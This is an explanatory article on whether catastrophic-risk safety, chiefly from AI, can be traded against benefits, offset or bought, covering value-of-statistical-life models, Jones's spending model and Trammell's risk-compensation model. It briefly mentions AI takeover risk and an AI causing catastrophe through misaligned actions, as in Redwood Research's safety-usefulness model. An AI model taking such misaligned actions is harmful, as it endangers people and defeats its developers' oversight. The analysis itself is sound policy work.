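# Whether safety against catastrophic risk can be traded, offset or bought

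## What it would mean to trade, offset or buy safety

Catastrophic risk is the probability of an event that kills or disempowers people on a very large scale. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The worst such event is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines it in economic terms as a catastrophe that kills everyone or leaves global welfare permanently at about zero. Many economic models and company policies treat safety from such events as a quantity that money and effort produce and that people may weigh against other goods. Critics answer that nobody can make up for a catastrophe, and that safety means not taking actions that could cause one.

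Suppose that a developer can release an AI system that adds one percentage point to the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The figure is invented, and lower than some people in the field expect. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from an AI safety research group, the author expects AI companies to impose a risk of AI takeover of something like 10 or 20 per cent a year. The developer in the example does not dispute its one percentage point. It proposes to make up for it, and it could mean any of four things by that:

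- The benefits justify the risk. The system will speed up medical research and make people richer, and the developer thinks these gains worth a percentage point.
- More safety effort will lower the risk. Safety effort is the money, labour or computing power that someone puts into reducing risk, and the developer would spend more of it on this system.
- The developer will reduce some other catastrophic risk. It might pay for vaccine plants that make a fatal pandemic one percentage point less likely.
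- The developer will donate to people who work on safety and leave the choice of project to them.

Extra safety effort would change the risk of the release itself. The other proposals would leave that risk unchanged and add benefits, a reduction in the danger from pandemics, or a payment.

Justifying the risk by its benefits is a trade-off, which means accepting less safety to get more of another good. A developer only has to make a trade-off once it has made all the improvements that require no sacrifice. Redwood Research describes that limit as a Pareto frontier, the set of options from which nobody can get more safety without giving up some usefulness. Better safety techniques push the frontier outwards, so a developer can get more safety for the same loss of usefulness.

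Cutting pandemic risk and donating are both offsets, which are separate acts intended to cancel the risk or harm that one's first act creates. The philosophers Barry and Cullity (2021) ask whether a course of conduct is permissible if one action in it imposes a risk that would be excessive on its own and another reduces risk by a corresponding amount. Apparently it is only sometimes permissible, and they propose a criterion for telling the cases apart. Anyone who accepts the vaccine plants as a full answer to the AI risk treats the two risks as fungible, meaning that they can be exchanged unit for unit without loss.

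Compensation means making a victim whole after a harm has happened. A driver's insurer can roughly do this for a broken leg. After extinction, nobody is left to pay or be paid, so the developer would have to make up for the risk in advance, based on an estimate.

In *AI and Asbestos*, an essay on how people in the technology industry excuse harm, Bjarnason calls both the trade-off and offset models inherently harmful when the risks are large. He objects to offsets because the destruction still happens and there is usually no concrete evidence of the benefit elsewhere. This objection is weaker against trade-offs, because someone who accepts a trade-off already admits the loss and claims only that it was worth it.

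### Safety as effort, as survival and as a property of acts

People in this dispute use the word "safety" for three things. One is effort. A company that reports how many of its staff work on safety is reporting an input. Redwood Research's term "safety budget" also describes an input, but a wider one, since it covers whatever usefulness a developer gives up for safety, up to not training or deploying a model at all.

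Sometimes they mean the survival probability, the chance that no existential catastrophe happens in the period considered. It depends on the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If *h*₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, *h*₂ in the second and so on, the survival probability over *n* years is

*S* = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ).

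A hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year gives a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5 per cent, chance of surviving a century. The developer's release would lower this to 89.5 per cent. It could do so through a single shock at the moment of release, after which the hazard rate returns to 0.1 per cent, or by permanently raising the hazard rate to about 0.111 per cent a year. The loss over the first century is the same in both cases. Over three centuries, however, the single shock lowers the chance of survival by about 0.8 of a percentage point and the permanent rise lowers it by about 2.4, so describing a risk as "one percentage point" is incomplete without the period it covers.

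Survival probability is much harder to measure than effort. The safety researcher Hollnagel, in *Resilience*, calls safety "the sum of the accidents that do not occur", and in slides (Hollnagel 2017) he concludes that nobody can observe or measure a non-event. In *Safety-III*, the engineer Leveson (2026) attacks much of Hollnagel's theory but also worries that when no losses occur, people conclude that the risk has gone down, although only their perception of it has changed. The resulting overconfidence may raise the real risk. The measurement problem is about as bad as it can be for existential catastrophe, because a surviving world looks much the same whether its risk was 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

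The quality of the estimate matters as well as its size. Möller, in *Safety and decision-making*, argues that common engineering principles make no sense if safety is only the reduction of risk, and that an adequate concept must include the reduction of uncertainty. Two developers may both estimate their added risk at one percentage point, one from long experience with similar systems and the other by guessing. On Möller's account, people are less safe with the second developer, even though the estimates are the same.

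Finally, an act can be called "safe" if it could not cause the catastrophe, or could do so only with negligible probability. This is close to the engineering idea of inherent safety, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains with the example of a flammable material. Inherent safety means replacing it with a material that does not burn. Secondary prevention means keeping it, removing sources of ignition and installing fire extinguishers. The main reason to prefer inherent safety is that as long as a hazard exists, an event nobody anticipated can set it off. An AI system without the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe resembles the material that does not burn, and a dangerous system under close monitoring resembles the flammable one with extinguishers around it.

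Whether an act is safe also depends on where and when someone does it. Leveson gives the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but safe to fire only in the desert. So a developer cannot establish that a release is safe by showing that the system works as designed.

This definition depends on which probabilities count as negligible. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* gives the example of driving a car, which always involves a small chance of doing something forbidden, such as killing a pedestrian. Prohibitions must therefore stop applying below some probability. But nobody has found a credible way to derive that threshold, and it seems implausible to set it without considering the benefits. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants safe acts to be a matter of principle, because benefits would then help determine which acts count as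 safe. It is also risky to rely on a calculation that a probability is negligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail, but a single fire or maintenance mistake can disable them together.

More safety effort can lead to a lower probability of survival. Suppose a developer has a modest system with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and an ambitious one with a 6 per cent chance, and it refuses to release anything above 3 per cent. It releases the modest system, so the probability of survival is 99 per cent, leaving all other dangers aside. The developer then doubles its safety effort, which halves both risks. The ambitious system's risk is now 3 per cent, which is within the developer's limit, so the developer releases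 it instead. The probability of survival falls to 97 per cent, even though each system is half as risky as before.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) reach a similar result in *AI Safety* using the example of a rock climber. Chalk is a safety device that helps her keep her grip. Without it, she falls from about four feet and gets up again, but chalk lets her climb to a height from which a fall may kill her. The same reasoning applies to AI if failures do more damage when the system is more powerful, and if the safety measure delays the first failure until the system is more powerful. Providing the measure then has lower expected utility than withholding it. The argument also requires that a fall happens eventually. It would not apply to a rope that catches her, and much of the disagreement about AI safety research is about whether a given technique is more like chalk or a rope.

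### The case against exchange

The objections to the developer's four proposals fit together into one argument. It is a reconstruction, and few authors hold every part of it.

1. Survival has no price in other goods.
2. Safety effort does not reliably yield survival, because people respond to it.
3. A cut in one risk does not cancel another.
4. A donation does not undo a contribution to risk.
5. Therefore safety requires refraining from unsafe acts.

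Premise (1) blocks the appeal to benefits, premise (2) the promise of more effort, premise (3) the vaccine plants and premise (4) the donation. The premises do not depend on one another. An economist may put a price on survival and still doubt that donations make it more likely, and a philosopher who thinks survival priceless may be willing to swap one extinction risk for a smaller one. The premises also need different kinds of support. Premise (1) is a claim about value, and premise (2) is a claim about behaviour, which evidence could in principle settle. Premise (3) looks arithmetically false, since adding a percentage point of risk in one place and removing one elsewhere can leave the total unchanged. Its defenders need a further reason, e.g. that the added risk is certain and the reduction speculative, or that the added risk and the reduction affect different people.

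Premises (1) to (4) do not entail (5) on their own. (5) also depends on the assumptions that an act that raises the risk of catastrophe is wrong unless something makes up for it, that the developer has no way to make up for it besides the four in the premises, and that refraining is safe. If releasing and refraining both carry some risk, someone who accepts (1) to (4) may have ruled out every way of choosing between them.

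One can also defend (5) directly. A side constraint, which forbids an act even when the act would lead to fewer acts of that kind overall, would support it, and so would a criminal law. *Extinction Bounties*, a campaign text calling for attempts to build unsafe AI to result in personal bankruptcy, addresses readers who agree that risking humanity "even slightly" should count as a crime. For them the developer's four proposals are irrelevant, as a burglar's gift to charity is irrelevant at his trial, and so is the truth of premises (1) to (4). But this defence faces the problem about driving. If "even slightly" has no lower limit, it forbids far too much, and if it has one, somebody has to say where it lies.

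### Safety as one value among several

The opposing view draws on ordinary technology and treats safety as one of the ways a technology can improve, along with speed, cost and power. Air brakes made trains safer, guards did the same for machine tools and antiseptics for surgery, and most people count all of these as progress. Some inventions improve several things at once, such as electric light, which was brighter than oil lamps and less likely to start a fire. When no invention does this, people have to decide how much of one thing to give up for another, and they can err in either direction. A regulator might approve a harmful drug, whose victims can be identified, or hold back a good one for two years, while people die of the disease and hardly anyone blames the regulator. Refusing to weigh safety against anything else therefore also causes deaths, though the people who die are hard to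 identify.

The same reasoning applies to catastrophic risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, further development can lower the risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making societies rich enough to be willing to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically above zero. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) discuss organisations or automated systems whose main purpose is to protect humanity from risks on this scale. Without these, Critch and Krueger expect that people may either give up a considerable amount of existential safety or curb many valuable activities that are too dangerous without such protection. Building safeguards is therefore very valuable, and abstaining from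 dangerous activities means losing their benefits.

In one definition from Redwood Research, safety is the probability that a developer's own AI does not directly cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions (actions that go against what its developers intend), and usefulness is the probability that other people do not cause one. A careful developer that holds back might leave the lead to a careless competitor, and would then have reduced the risk from its own AI but raised the risk from others. This argument is weak because every developer can make it about its competitors. Redwood Research also limits the model to cases where whoever chooses the safety measures cares about actual risk. A company that acts to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff will choose measures for that purpose, and may spend a large budget on them with little effect on the risk of catastrophe.

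Weighing risks against benefits does not have to favour the developer. In much technical work, "risk" means probability multiplied by severity. With eight billion people alive, a one-percentage-point chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Economists can compare that figure with benefits using the value of a statistical life (what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut), and a release would need enormous benefits to pass. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, bases the case for preventing catastrophes on standard cost-benefit analysis of this kind. It contrasts this case with a prominent argument from longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously in what we ought to do now. That argument implies that humanity should reduce existential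 risk even if people alive today must make extreme sacrifices, and the paper concludes that democratic governments cannot base policy on it. Premise (1) raises the same difficulty, and its defenders have to accept such sacrifices or explain what limits them.

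## Whether survival has a price in money and other benefits

People put a price on small changes in their chance of survival whenever they buy a smoke alarm or demand extra pay for a dangerous job. Economists summarise these choices as the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This doesn't imply that any of them would agree to die for $10 million, because each was paying only for a small reduction in risk.

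Shulman and Thornley say researchers can find the figure by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what people buy and which jobs they take. American agencies mostly use the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. Agencies multiply the figure by the number of deaths they expect a rule to prevent and compare the result with the cost of the rule. This practice is the most direct challenge to premise (1), that survival has no price in other goods.

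### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied the measure to AI. At $10 million a life, a person would pay 1 per cent of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. This is more than a year's output per head in the United States, about $85,000, because the payment improves the chance of living out the rest of a life, perhaps 40 years. Spread over two decades, it comes to roughly 5 per cent of output a year.

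This sum is what people would pay to remove the risk entirely. How much they should actually spend depends on what the spending achieves, and Jones builds a model to find out. A single agent represents everyone and cares only about her own life. She divides her income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. A catastrophe may happen once, at the end of a first period of about ten years, with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as she spends more. She chooses *x* to maximise

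*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*,

where *u*(*c*) is the utility of consuming now, *V* is the utility of the rest of her life if she survives, and *β* discounts it because it comes later. At the best level of spending, one more dollar does equally good work in either use. This is the first-order condition:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*.

On the left is the utility she loses by consuming one dollar less. On the right is the amount by which that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of her future. If the right side is larger, she should spend more. Jones rearranges the condition to give the share of income *s* that she spends on safety:

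*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × (value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption),

where *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for *η*, 1 per cent for the risk and 180 for the last term ($10 million divided by consumption of $56,000), the right side is 1.8 per cent.

For a fuller answer he has to say how spending turns into lower risk. He uses

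*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*).

Here *δ*₀ is the risk without spending, *φ* is the fraction of it that money can remove, and *α* is how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, *δ*₀ is 1 per cent and half of it is removable. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of that half, lowering the risk to 0.75 per cent. With these values, the agent spends 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share of output spent each year falls to 5.9 per cent.

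Summaries of the paper give different numbers because it has several results. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly varied assumptions. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk range up to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent. Jones repeated these figures in slides from August 2025. In the abstract of the published book chapter, he claims only that spending at least 1 per cent a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, converts this to more than $310 billion.

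The larger shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's own valuation. Spending 15.8 per cent of output for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output, but he values removing all the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's output. The agent therefore pays more than twice what complete success is worth to her. The model appears to include the cost of only one year of lower consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. Including all ten years has the same effect on the result as dividing the risk by ten. A 1 per cent risk would then justify no spending under the baseline assumptions, because Jones gets zero for a risk of 0.1 per cent. A 5 per cent risk would justify a share of 8.3 per cent, and a 10 per cent risk would justify 15.8 per cent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers with a median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates can still defend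 very high spending, but someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent can't, unless the first dollars of safety spending achieve more than twice what the baseline assumes.

Jones's model also assumes that somebody builds AI. The agent's income grows quickly because of AI, and she chooses only how much of it to spend on safety. Jones considered whether to build AI in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, doubts that the choice of how much to spend on safety can be separated from the choice of whether to build AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies develop it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a related model in which the agent can decline the technology. They find that she would spend enormous sums on safety and in some cases would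 prefer that nobody develop AI. So even someone who accepts every number in Jones's model learns only how much safety to buy once AI is coming. The developer with the one-percentage-point release is asking for permission to add to the risk, which the model doesn't address.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the argument that overshoots

Shulman and Thornley apply the value of a statistical life to government spending on reducing the combined risk from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They use published estimates to put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people at 17 per cent or more over the next century. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.85 per cent a decade. An average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

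They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. The catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
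2. Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, this is $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs by about 60 per cent, even with a low value of life, a high discount rate and no weight on foreigners. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. The least certain assumption is that the package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. With their other cautious assumptions, the package would break even at about 1 in 1,600, which leaves little room for the judgement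 to be too optimistic. Their paper and Jones's use similar values of life and differ mainly on how much safety a dollar buys. Shulman and Thornley assume that a dollar of prevention lowers an American's risk of death more than ten times as much as it does in Jones's baseline.

Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument would require too much sacrifice. Its premise is that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. This implies sacrifices such as paying researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, and building underground colonies whose residents never leave. To pay for these, governments would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and the arts, and they would lose most of their support.

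Shulman and Thornley also think such a policy would gain little, because the best measures against existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys humanity, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point. For projects that hardly benefit anyone alive, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, Shulman and Thornley would count what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. Five dollars a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year.

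### From small risks to certain death

Nearly all the evidence for the value of a statistical life concerns risks of around 1 in 10,000, and multiplying it does not give a value for certain death. At $10 million a life, Americans together would pay nearly 120 years of the country's output to avoid certain extinction, which is more than they have. There is no such limit on what people may demand for accepting a risk, and perhaps no sum would be enough for certain death, because they would not be alive to spend it. The developer is asking people to accept a risk, so the relevant amount is what they would demand.

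Lashkari's slides contain the condition from which economists derive the value of a statistical life, and it also applies to larger risks. Let *p* be a person's risk of death and *w* her wealth, and let the utility of being dead be zero. She is indifferent between all combinations of risk and wealth for which

(1 − *p*) × *u*(*w*)

is the same. If *p* goes up, *w* has to go up to make up for it. Whether it can go up far enough depends on whether utility has a ceiling, meaning a level that no amount of wealth can exceed.

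The table gives the multiple of her present consumption that someone would need, for life, to accept a one-off risk of death now. She has 40 years to live and values them at 180 years of consumption, as in Jones's baseline. The calculation ignores discounting. If *c* is her yearly consumption as a multiple of its present level, utility with a ceiling is 5.5 − 1/*c*, which has the curvature Jones assumes, and utility without one is 4.5 + ln *c*.

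| Risk of death | Utility with a ceiling | Utility without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0005 | 1.0005 |
| 1% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.65 |
| 15% | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 20% | no amount | 3.1 |
| 50% | no amount | 90 |

To accept a 1 per cent risk, she wants about 5 per cent more consumption, which over 40 years is close to Jones's $100,000. A person whose utility has a ceiling refuses every offer once the risk exceeds about 18 per cent, because even unlimited wealth would not make up for the chance of losing what she has. Without a ceiling, a large enough offer would persuade her to take any risk short of certainty. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online summary of Jones's earlier paper, draws the extreme conclusion that infinite economic growth could then justify any risk of extinction below 100 per cent.

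The columns barely differ at the risks people face in ordinary jobs, so a single estimate of the value of a statistical life cannot show which of them is right. How that value rises with income provides some indirect evidence. Lashkari's figures imply that utility flattens out more slowly than Jones assumes, with a curvature of 0.3 to 0.8 instead of 2, and utility has no ceiling at any constant curvature of 1 or less. But the answer for large risks depends on the utility of someone 90 times as rich as she is now, and comparisons between people on ordinary incomes provide little evidence about that.

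If people's own choices decide the matter, premise (1) is false for a 1 per cent risk to a single life, because most people would accept that risk for a large enough but realistic benefit. The premise may well be true for a 20 per cent risk.

### Whether extinction costs more than everyone's death

Applying these prices to extinction assumes that extinction is as bad as the sum of all individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, and Lashkari both question this assumption in their comments on Jones. A worker who takes a dangerous job can expect that if he dies, his family will live on, inherit his savings and perhaps collect insurance. Extinction would also kill his heirs and everyone else who could receive a payment. The developer could pay people in advance, but they could use the money only while they lived. A price taken from wages in dangerous jobs is therefore probably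 too low for extinction.

Chevalier's evidence suggests a lower figure than Jones's. She compares AI with asteroids, which can also cause extinction. A government that deflects an asteroid cannot protect only its own citizens. She puts the yearly risk of an impact that destroys the United States at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that American work on planetary defence has halved it. Over ten years, this lowers each American's risk of death by 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,000 lives on average in a population of 340 million. The programme cost about $3 billion, so the country has spent as if a life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's calculation implies.

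Chevalier's estimate is better evidence of how governments behave than of what survival is worth to Americans or anyone else. She cites a survey in which only 9 per cent opposed asteroid defence by NASA and 60 per cent wanted it to be the agency's highest priority. She suggests that the public may have trouble judging very small probabilities, and that countries leave the expense to others because everyone benefits when an asteroid is deflected. Both problems are likely to be worse for AI, because nobody can calculate the risk the way they can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and because rivals profit when one country holds back.

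Nobody can ask future people what they would pay for safety, so any weight they get has to come from people alive now. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the best spending share in his baseline rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. Living people's concern for the future is also hard to measure reliably. Shulman and Thornley report a study in which 23 per cent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were also told to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. A price based on judgements that shift this much with the wording of a question is a poor guide to what future people would lose, if never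 existing is a loss to them at all. Many people deny that it is, and on their view it is no objection to the price that future people have not consented to it.

### Absolute priority for survival

Someone who distrusts all these prices may want to give survival absolute priority, always choosing the option with the highest probability of survival and considering other goods only to break ties. But then any reduction in risk, however tiny, outranks every other good. A policy that raised humanity's chance of surviving the century from 90.5 per cent to 90.5000001 per cent would be required even if it left everyone poor and in pain. Almost any large policy has some effect on the risk of war, pandemics or dangerous technology, so ties would be very rare and in practice no other good would ever count.

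Shulman and Thornley's objection to the longtermist argument applies more strongly here. Someone who gives survival absolute priority must accept impoverishing the living for any gain in the chance of survival, however small, while a longtermist who puts an enormous but finite value on the future can refuse if the gain is small enough. Absolute priority also doesn't reliably support the conclusion that safety requires refraining from unsafe acts. If a dangerous release lowered the total risk by one part in a billion, say by keeping a worse developer out of the market, absolute priority would require the release.

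One could give survival priority over other benefits only when the risk is above a threshold, and some legal standards exclude cost when they set limits for particular hazards. But this rule would be strange as a theory of value. If the threshold were 1 per cent, any sacrifice would be worth making to reduce a risk from 1.0001 per cent to 1 per cent, but the next reduction of the same size would have no priority.

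One can also reject absolute priority for survival and still refuse to put a money value on it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recently made a similar refusal for a more ordinary danger, air pollution. In January 2026, it stopped putting a money value on the lives that new clean-air rules would save from fine particles and ozone, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported. The agency said its earlier figures conveyed more certainty than was warranted, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026). It would still calculate the cut in emissions. Critics objected that lives without a money value would count for nothing beside costs in dollars. The think tank report *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from Resources for the Future,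 answers the EPA that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty, and it defends the value of a statistical life as the best method. Survival could likewise count for nothing in a budget debate if people call it priceless, unless some other rule protects it.

### A price that rises with the risk

Between a fixed price and absolute priority there is the view that survival has a very high price, which rises with the size of the risk. This follows from the indifference condition. The extra wealth that a person needs for a small further increase in risk is

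*u*(*w*) / ((1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*))

per unit of risk. For small risks this is the ordinary value of a statistical life. It rises with *p* because she is less likely to be alive to enjoy the money, and because each further dollar adds less to her life once earlier payments have made her richer. With the ceiling from the table, the first percentage point of risk costs 5 per cent of present consumption, the step from 9 to 10 per cent costs 20 per cent, and the step from 14 to 15 per cent costs 112 per cent.

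The view explains why people cross roads and take dangerous jobs but would refuse any sum for a large chance of death, and it doesn't require a society to ruin itself to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. Applying it still requires a figure for the value of remaining life, an answer about the ceiling if the risk is large, and a probability. Lashkari asks whether people should judge such choices by the worst probability they find plausible instead of by a single best estimate. Under that rule, a developer whose best estimate is 1 per cent, but who cannot rule out 10 per cent, would have to offer to double people's present consumption instead of raising it by 5 per cent.

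The price of the example developer's one percentage point of risk also depends on the risks that other companies impose. Suppose fifteen developers each add one percentage point and each offer benefits worth 5 per cent of everyone's consumption, which would be a fair price if only one developer were adding risk. Together they offer 75 per cent more consumption, but people whose utility has a ceiling would want almost 390 per cent more to accept a 15 per cent risk. With twenty developers, no offer would be enough for them.

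## Why safety work can lead to more dangerous actions

Drivers slow down on ice and speed up again when the road is dry. People may likewise use a system more dangerously once it becomes safer, which is called risk compensation or the Peltzman effect. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled the benefits of safer cars by driving worse. Premise (2), that safety effort does not reliably yield survival because people respond to it, depends on how large the response is.

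Suppose a device halves a driver's chance of injury in each accident. If he then has 50 per cent more accidents, he still suffers 25 per cent fewer injuries. If he has twice as many accidents, he suffers the same number of injuries as before, and if he has three times as many, he suffers 50 per cent more. The developer with the 3 per cent limit, which doubled its safety effort and then released a more dangerous system, was like the driver with three times as many accidents. Its fixed limit made that outcome possible, but a developer without one can also end up with more risk than before.

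### Trammell's model of a laboratory

In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell describes an AI laboratory that knows the risks exactly and does not want a catastrophe. People outside the laboratory first choose an amount of safety effort *S*, which is above zero. The laboratory sees *S* and then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is or how widely it deploys it. *C* = 0 is the most it can do without any risk. The AI then either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

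*P* = *e*^(−*C*/*S*).

With *S* = 2 and *C* = 1, this is 61 per cent. If *S* doubled and *C* stayed the same, it would rise to 78 per cent.

The laboratory's utility is zero if the catastrophe happens and *C* + *k* if it doesn't, where *k* is how much better the laboratory thinks life without AI is than catastrophe. Utility rises in a straight line with *C* only because Trammell defines a unit of capability as whatever increase is worth one unit of utility to the laboratory. He does assume that there is no limit to this utility. The laboratory maximises

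*e*^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

Differentiating with respect to *C* and setting the result to zero gives

*e*^(−*C*/*S*) × [1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*] = 0.

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be, and the best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is no larger than *k*, the bracket is negative for every positive *C*, and the laboratory stays at *C* = 0. Otherwise the probability of survival is

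*P* = *e*^(−(*S* − *k*)/*S*) = *e*^(−1 + *k*/*S*).

A laboratory with *k* = 0 thinks life without AI is as bad as catastrophe. The chance of survival is then *e*^(−1), or about 37 per cent, however much safety effort others supply. With *k* = 1, it falls from 100 per cent at *S* = 1 to 61 per cent at *S* = 2 and 47 per cent at *S* = 4. Trammell thinks a positive *k* is the typical case, so in this model safety work typically lowers the chance of survival.

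This happens because the laboratory adds capability until one more unit would raise its utility by the same percentage as it lowers the chance of survival. The gain is 1/(*C* + *k*) and the loss is 1/*S*. Doubling *S* halves the loss, so *C* + *k* has to double too. With *k* = 1, doubling safety effort from *S* = 2 to *S* = 4 raises *C* + *k* from 2 to 4, which triples capability from *C* = 1 to *C* = 3.

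The laboratory is better off at each step, since its expected utility rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89, but other people may not be. Someone who values AI as the laboratory does but puts the value of life without it at 3 instead of 1 has an expected utility of 3 at *S* = 1, 2.4 at *S* = 2 and 2.8 at *S* = 4. Both higher levels of safety effort leave her worse off than *S* = 1, even if she paid for the increase.

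### Safety effort as a cut in the price of capability

The laboratory gains capability by accepting a lower chance of survival. At *S* = 2, lowering that chance by 39 percentage points allows one unit of capability. At *S* = 4, the same reduction allows two units. Safety effort therefore makes a given level of capability less risky, but the laboratory won't necessarily end up safer, because it may respond by pursuing more capability.

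Trammell compares the laboratory to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes, which stand for capability and survival. A government that wants her to eat more potatoes would be unwise to subsidise carrot farming. When *k* = 0, the laboratory's utility is *P* × *C*. A shopper with preferences of this form spends a fixed share of her budget on each good, so cheaper carrots don't change how many potatoes she buys. When *k* is positive, the laboratory gets some utility from survival even without capability, so it can forgo capability when gaining it would greatly reduce the chance of survival. As that reduction becomes smaller, the laboratory chooses more capability and accepts a lower chance of survival.

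Some of this effect is hard to avoid, because survival is already certain at *C* = 0 and a safety measure can improve it only at higher levels of capability. But measures differ in the levels at which they help most. Suppose again that *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, so the laboratory chooses *C* = 1. A technique equivalent to doubling *S* for systems of every size leads it to choose *C* = 3, and survival falls to 47 per cent. If the technique works only for systems up to *C* = 1, the laboratory stays at *C* = 1 and survival rises to 78 per cent.

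Trammell therefore recommends, other things being equal, working on the safety of systems that developers will deploy anyway rather than more capable ones that they are holding back out of fear. This advice is awkward for researchers who want to make the most powerful future systems safe. However, he notes that developers may already do much of the safety work on systems close to release, which is a reason for outside researchers to focus on later ones.

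### When the response weakens or reverses

Unlimited benefits are the least realistic part of the model. More capability costs money, and at some point it would not be worth buying even if it were perfectly safe. The table shows the probability of survival with and without a limit on benefits, and for other values of *k*.

| Safety effort *S* | *k* = 1, no limit | *k* = 1, *C* at most 3 | *k* = 0, no limit | *k* = −1, no limit |
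|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% | 37% | 29% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% | 37% | 32% |
| 32 | 38% | 91% | 37% | 36% |

If the capability a laboratory wants is limited, more safety work lowers the chance of survival until the laboratory has all it wants. Further safety work then raises the chance, because the laboratory has no reason to take more risk in exchange. Trammell expects this U-shape to be typical, and his example is the aeroplane. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety work raised the number of accidents by making flight usable. Later safety work greatly lowered the chance of a crash on each flight, and airlines had little reason to offset this by flying recklessly, which would have saved passengers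 only a little money and a few minutes. Heroin may still be on the falling side of the U, where added safety increases deaths. It kills fewer people than alcohol, and Trammell thinks that if it were exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it and more would die.

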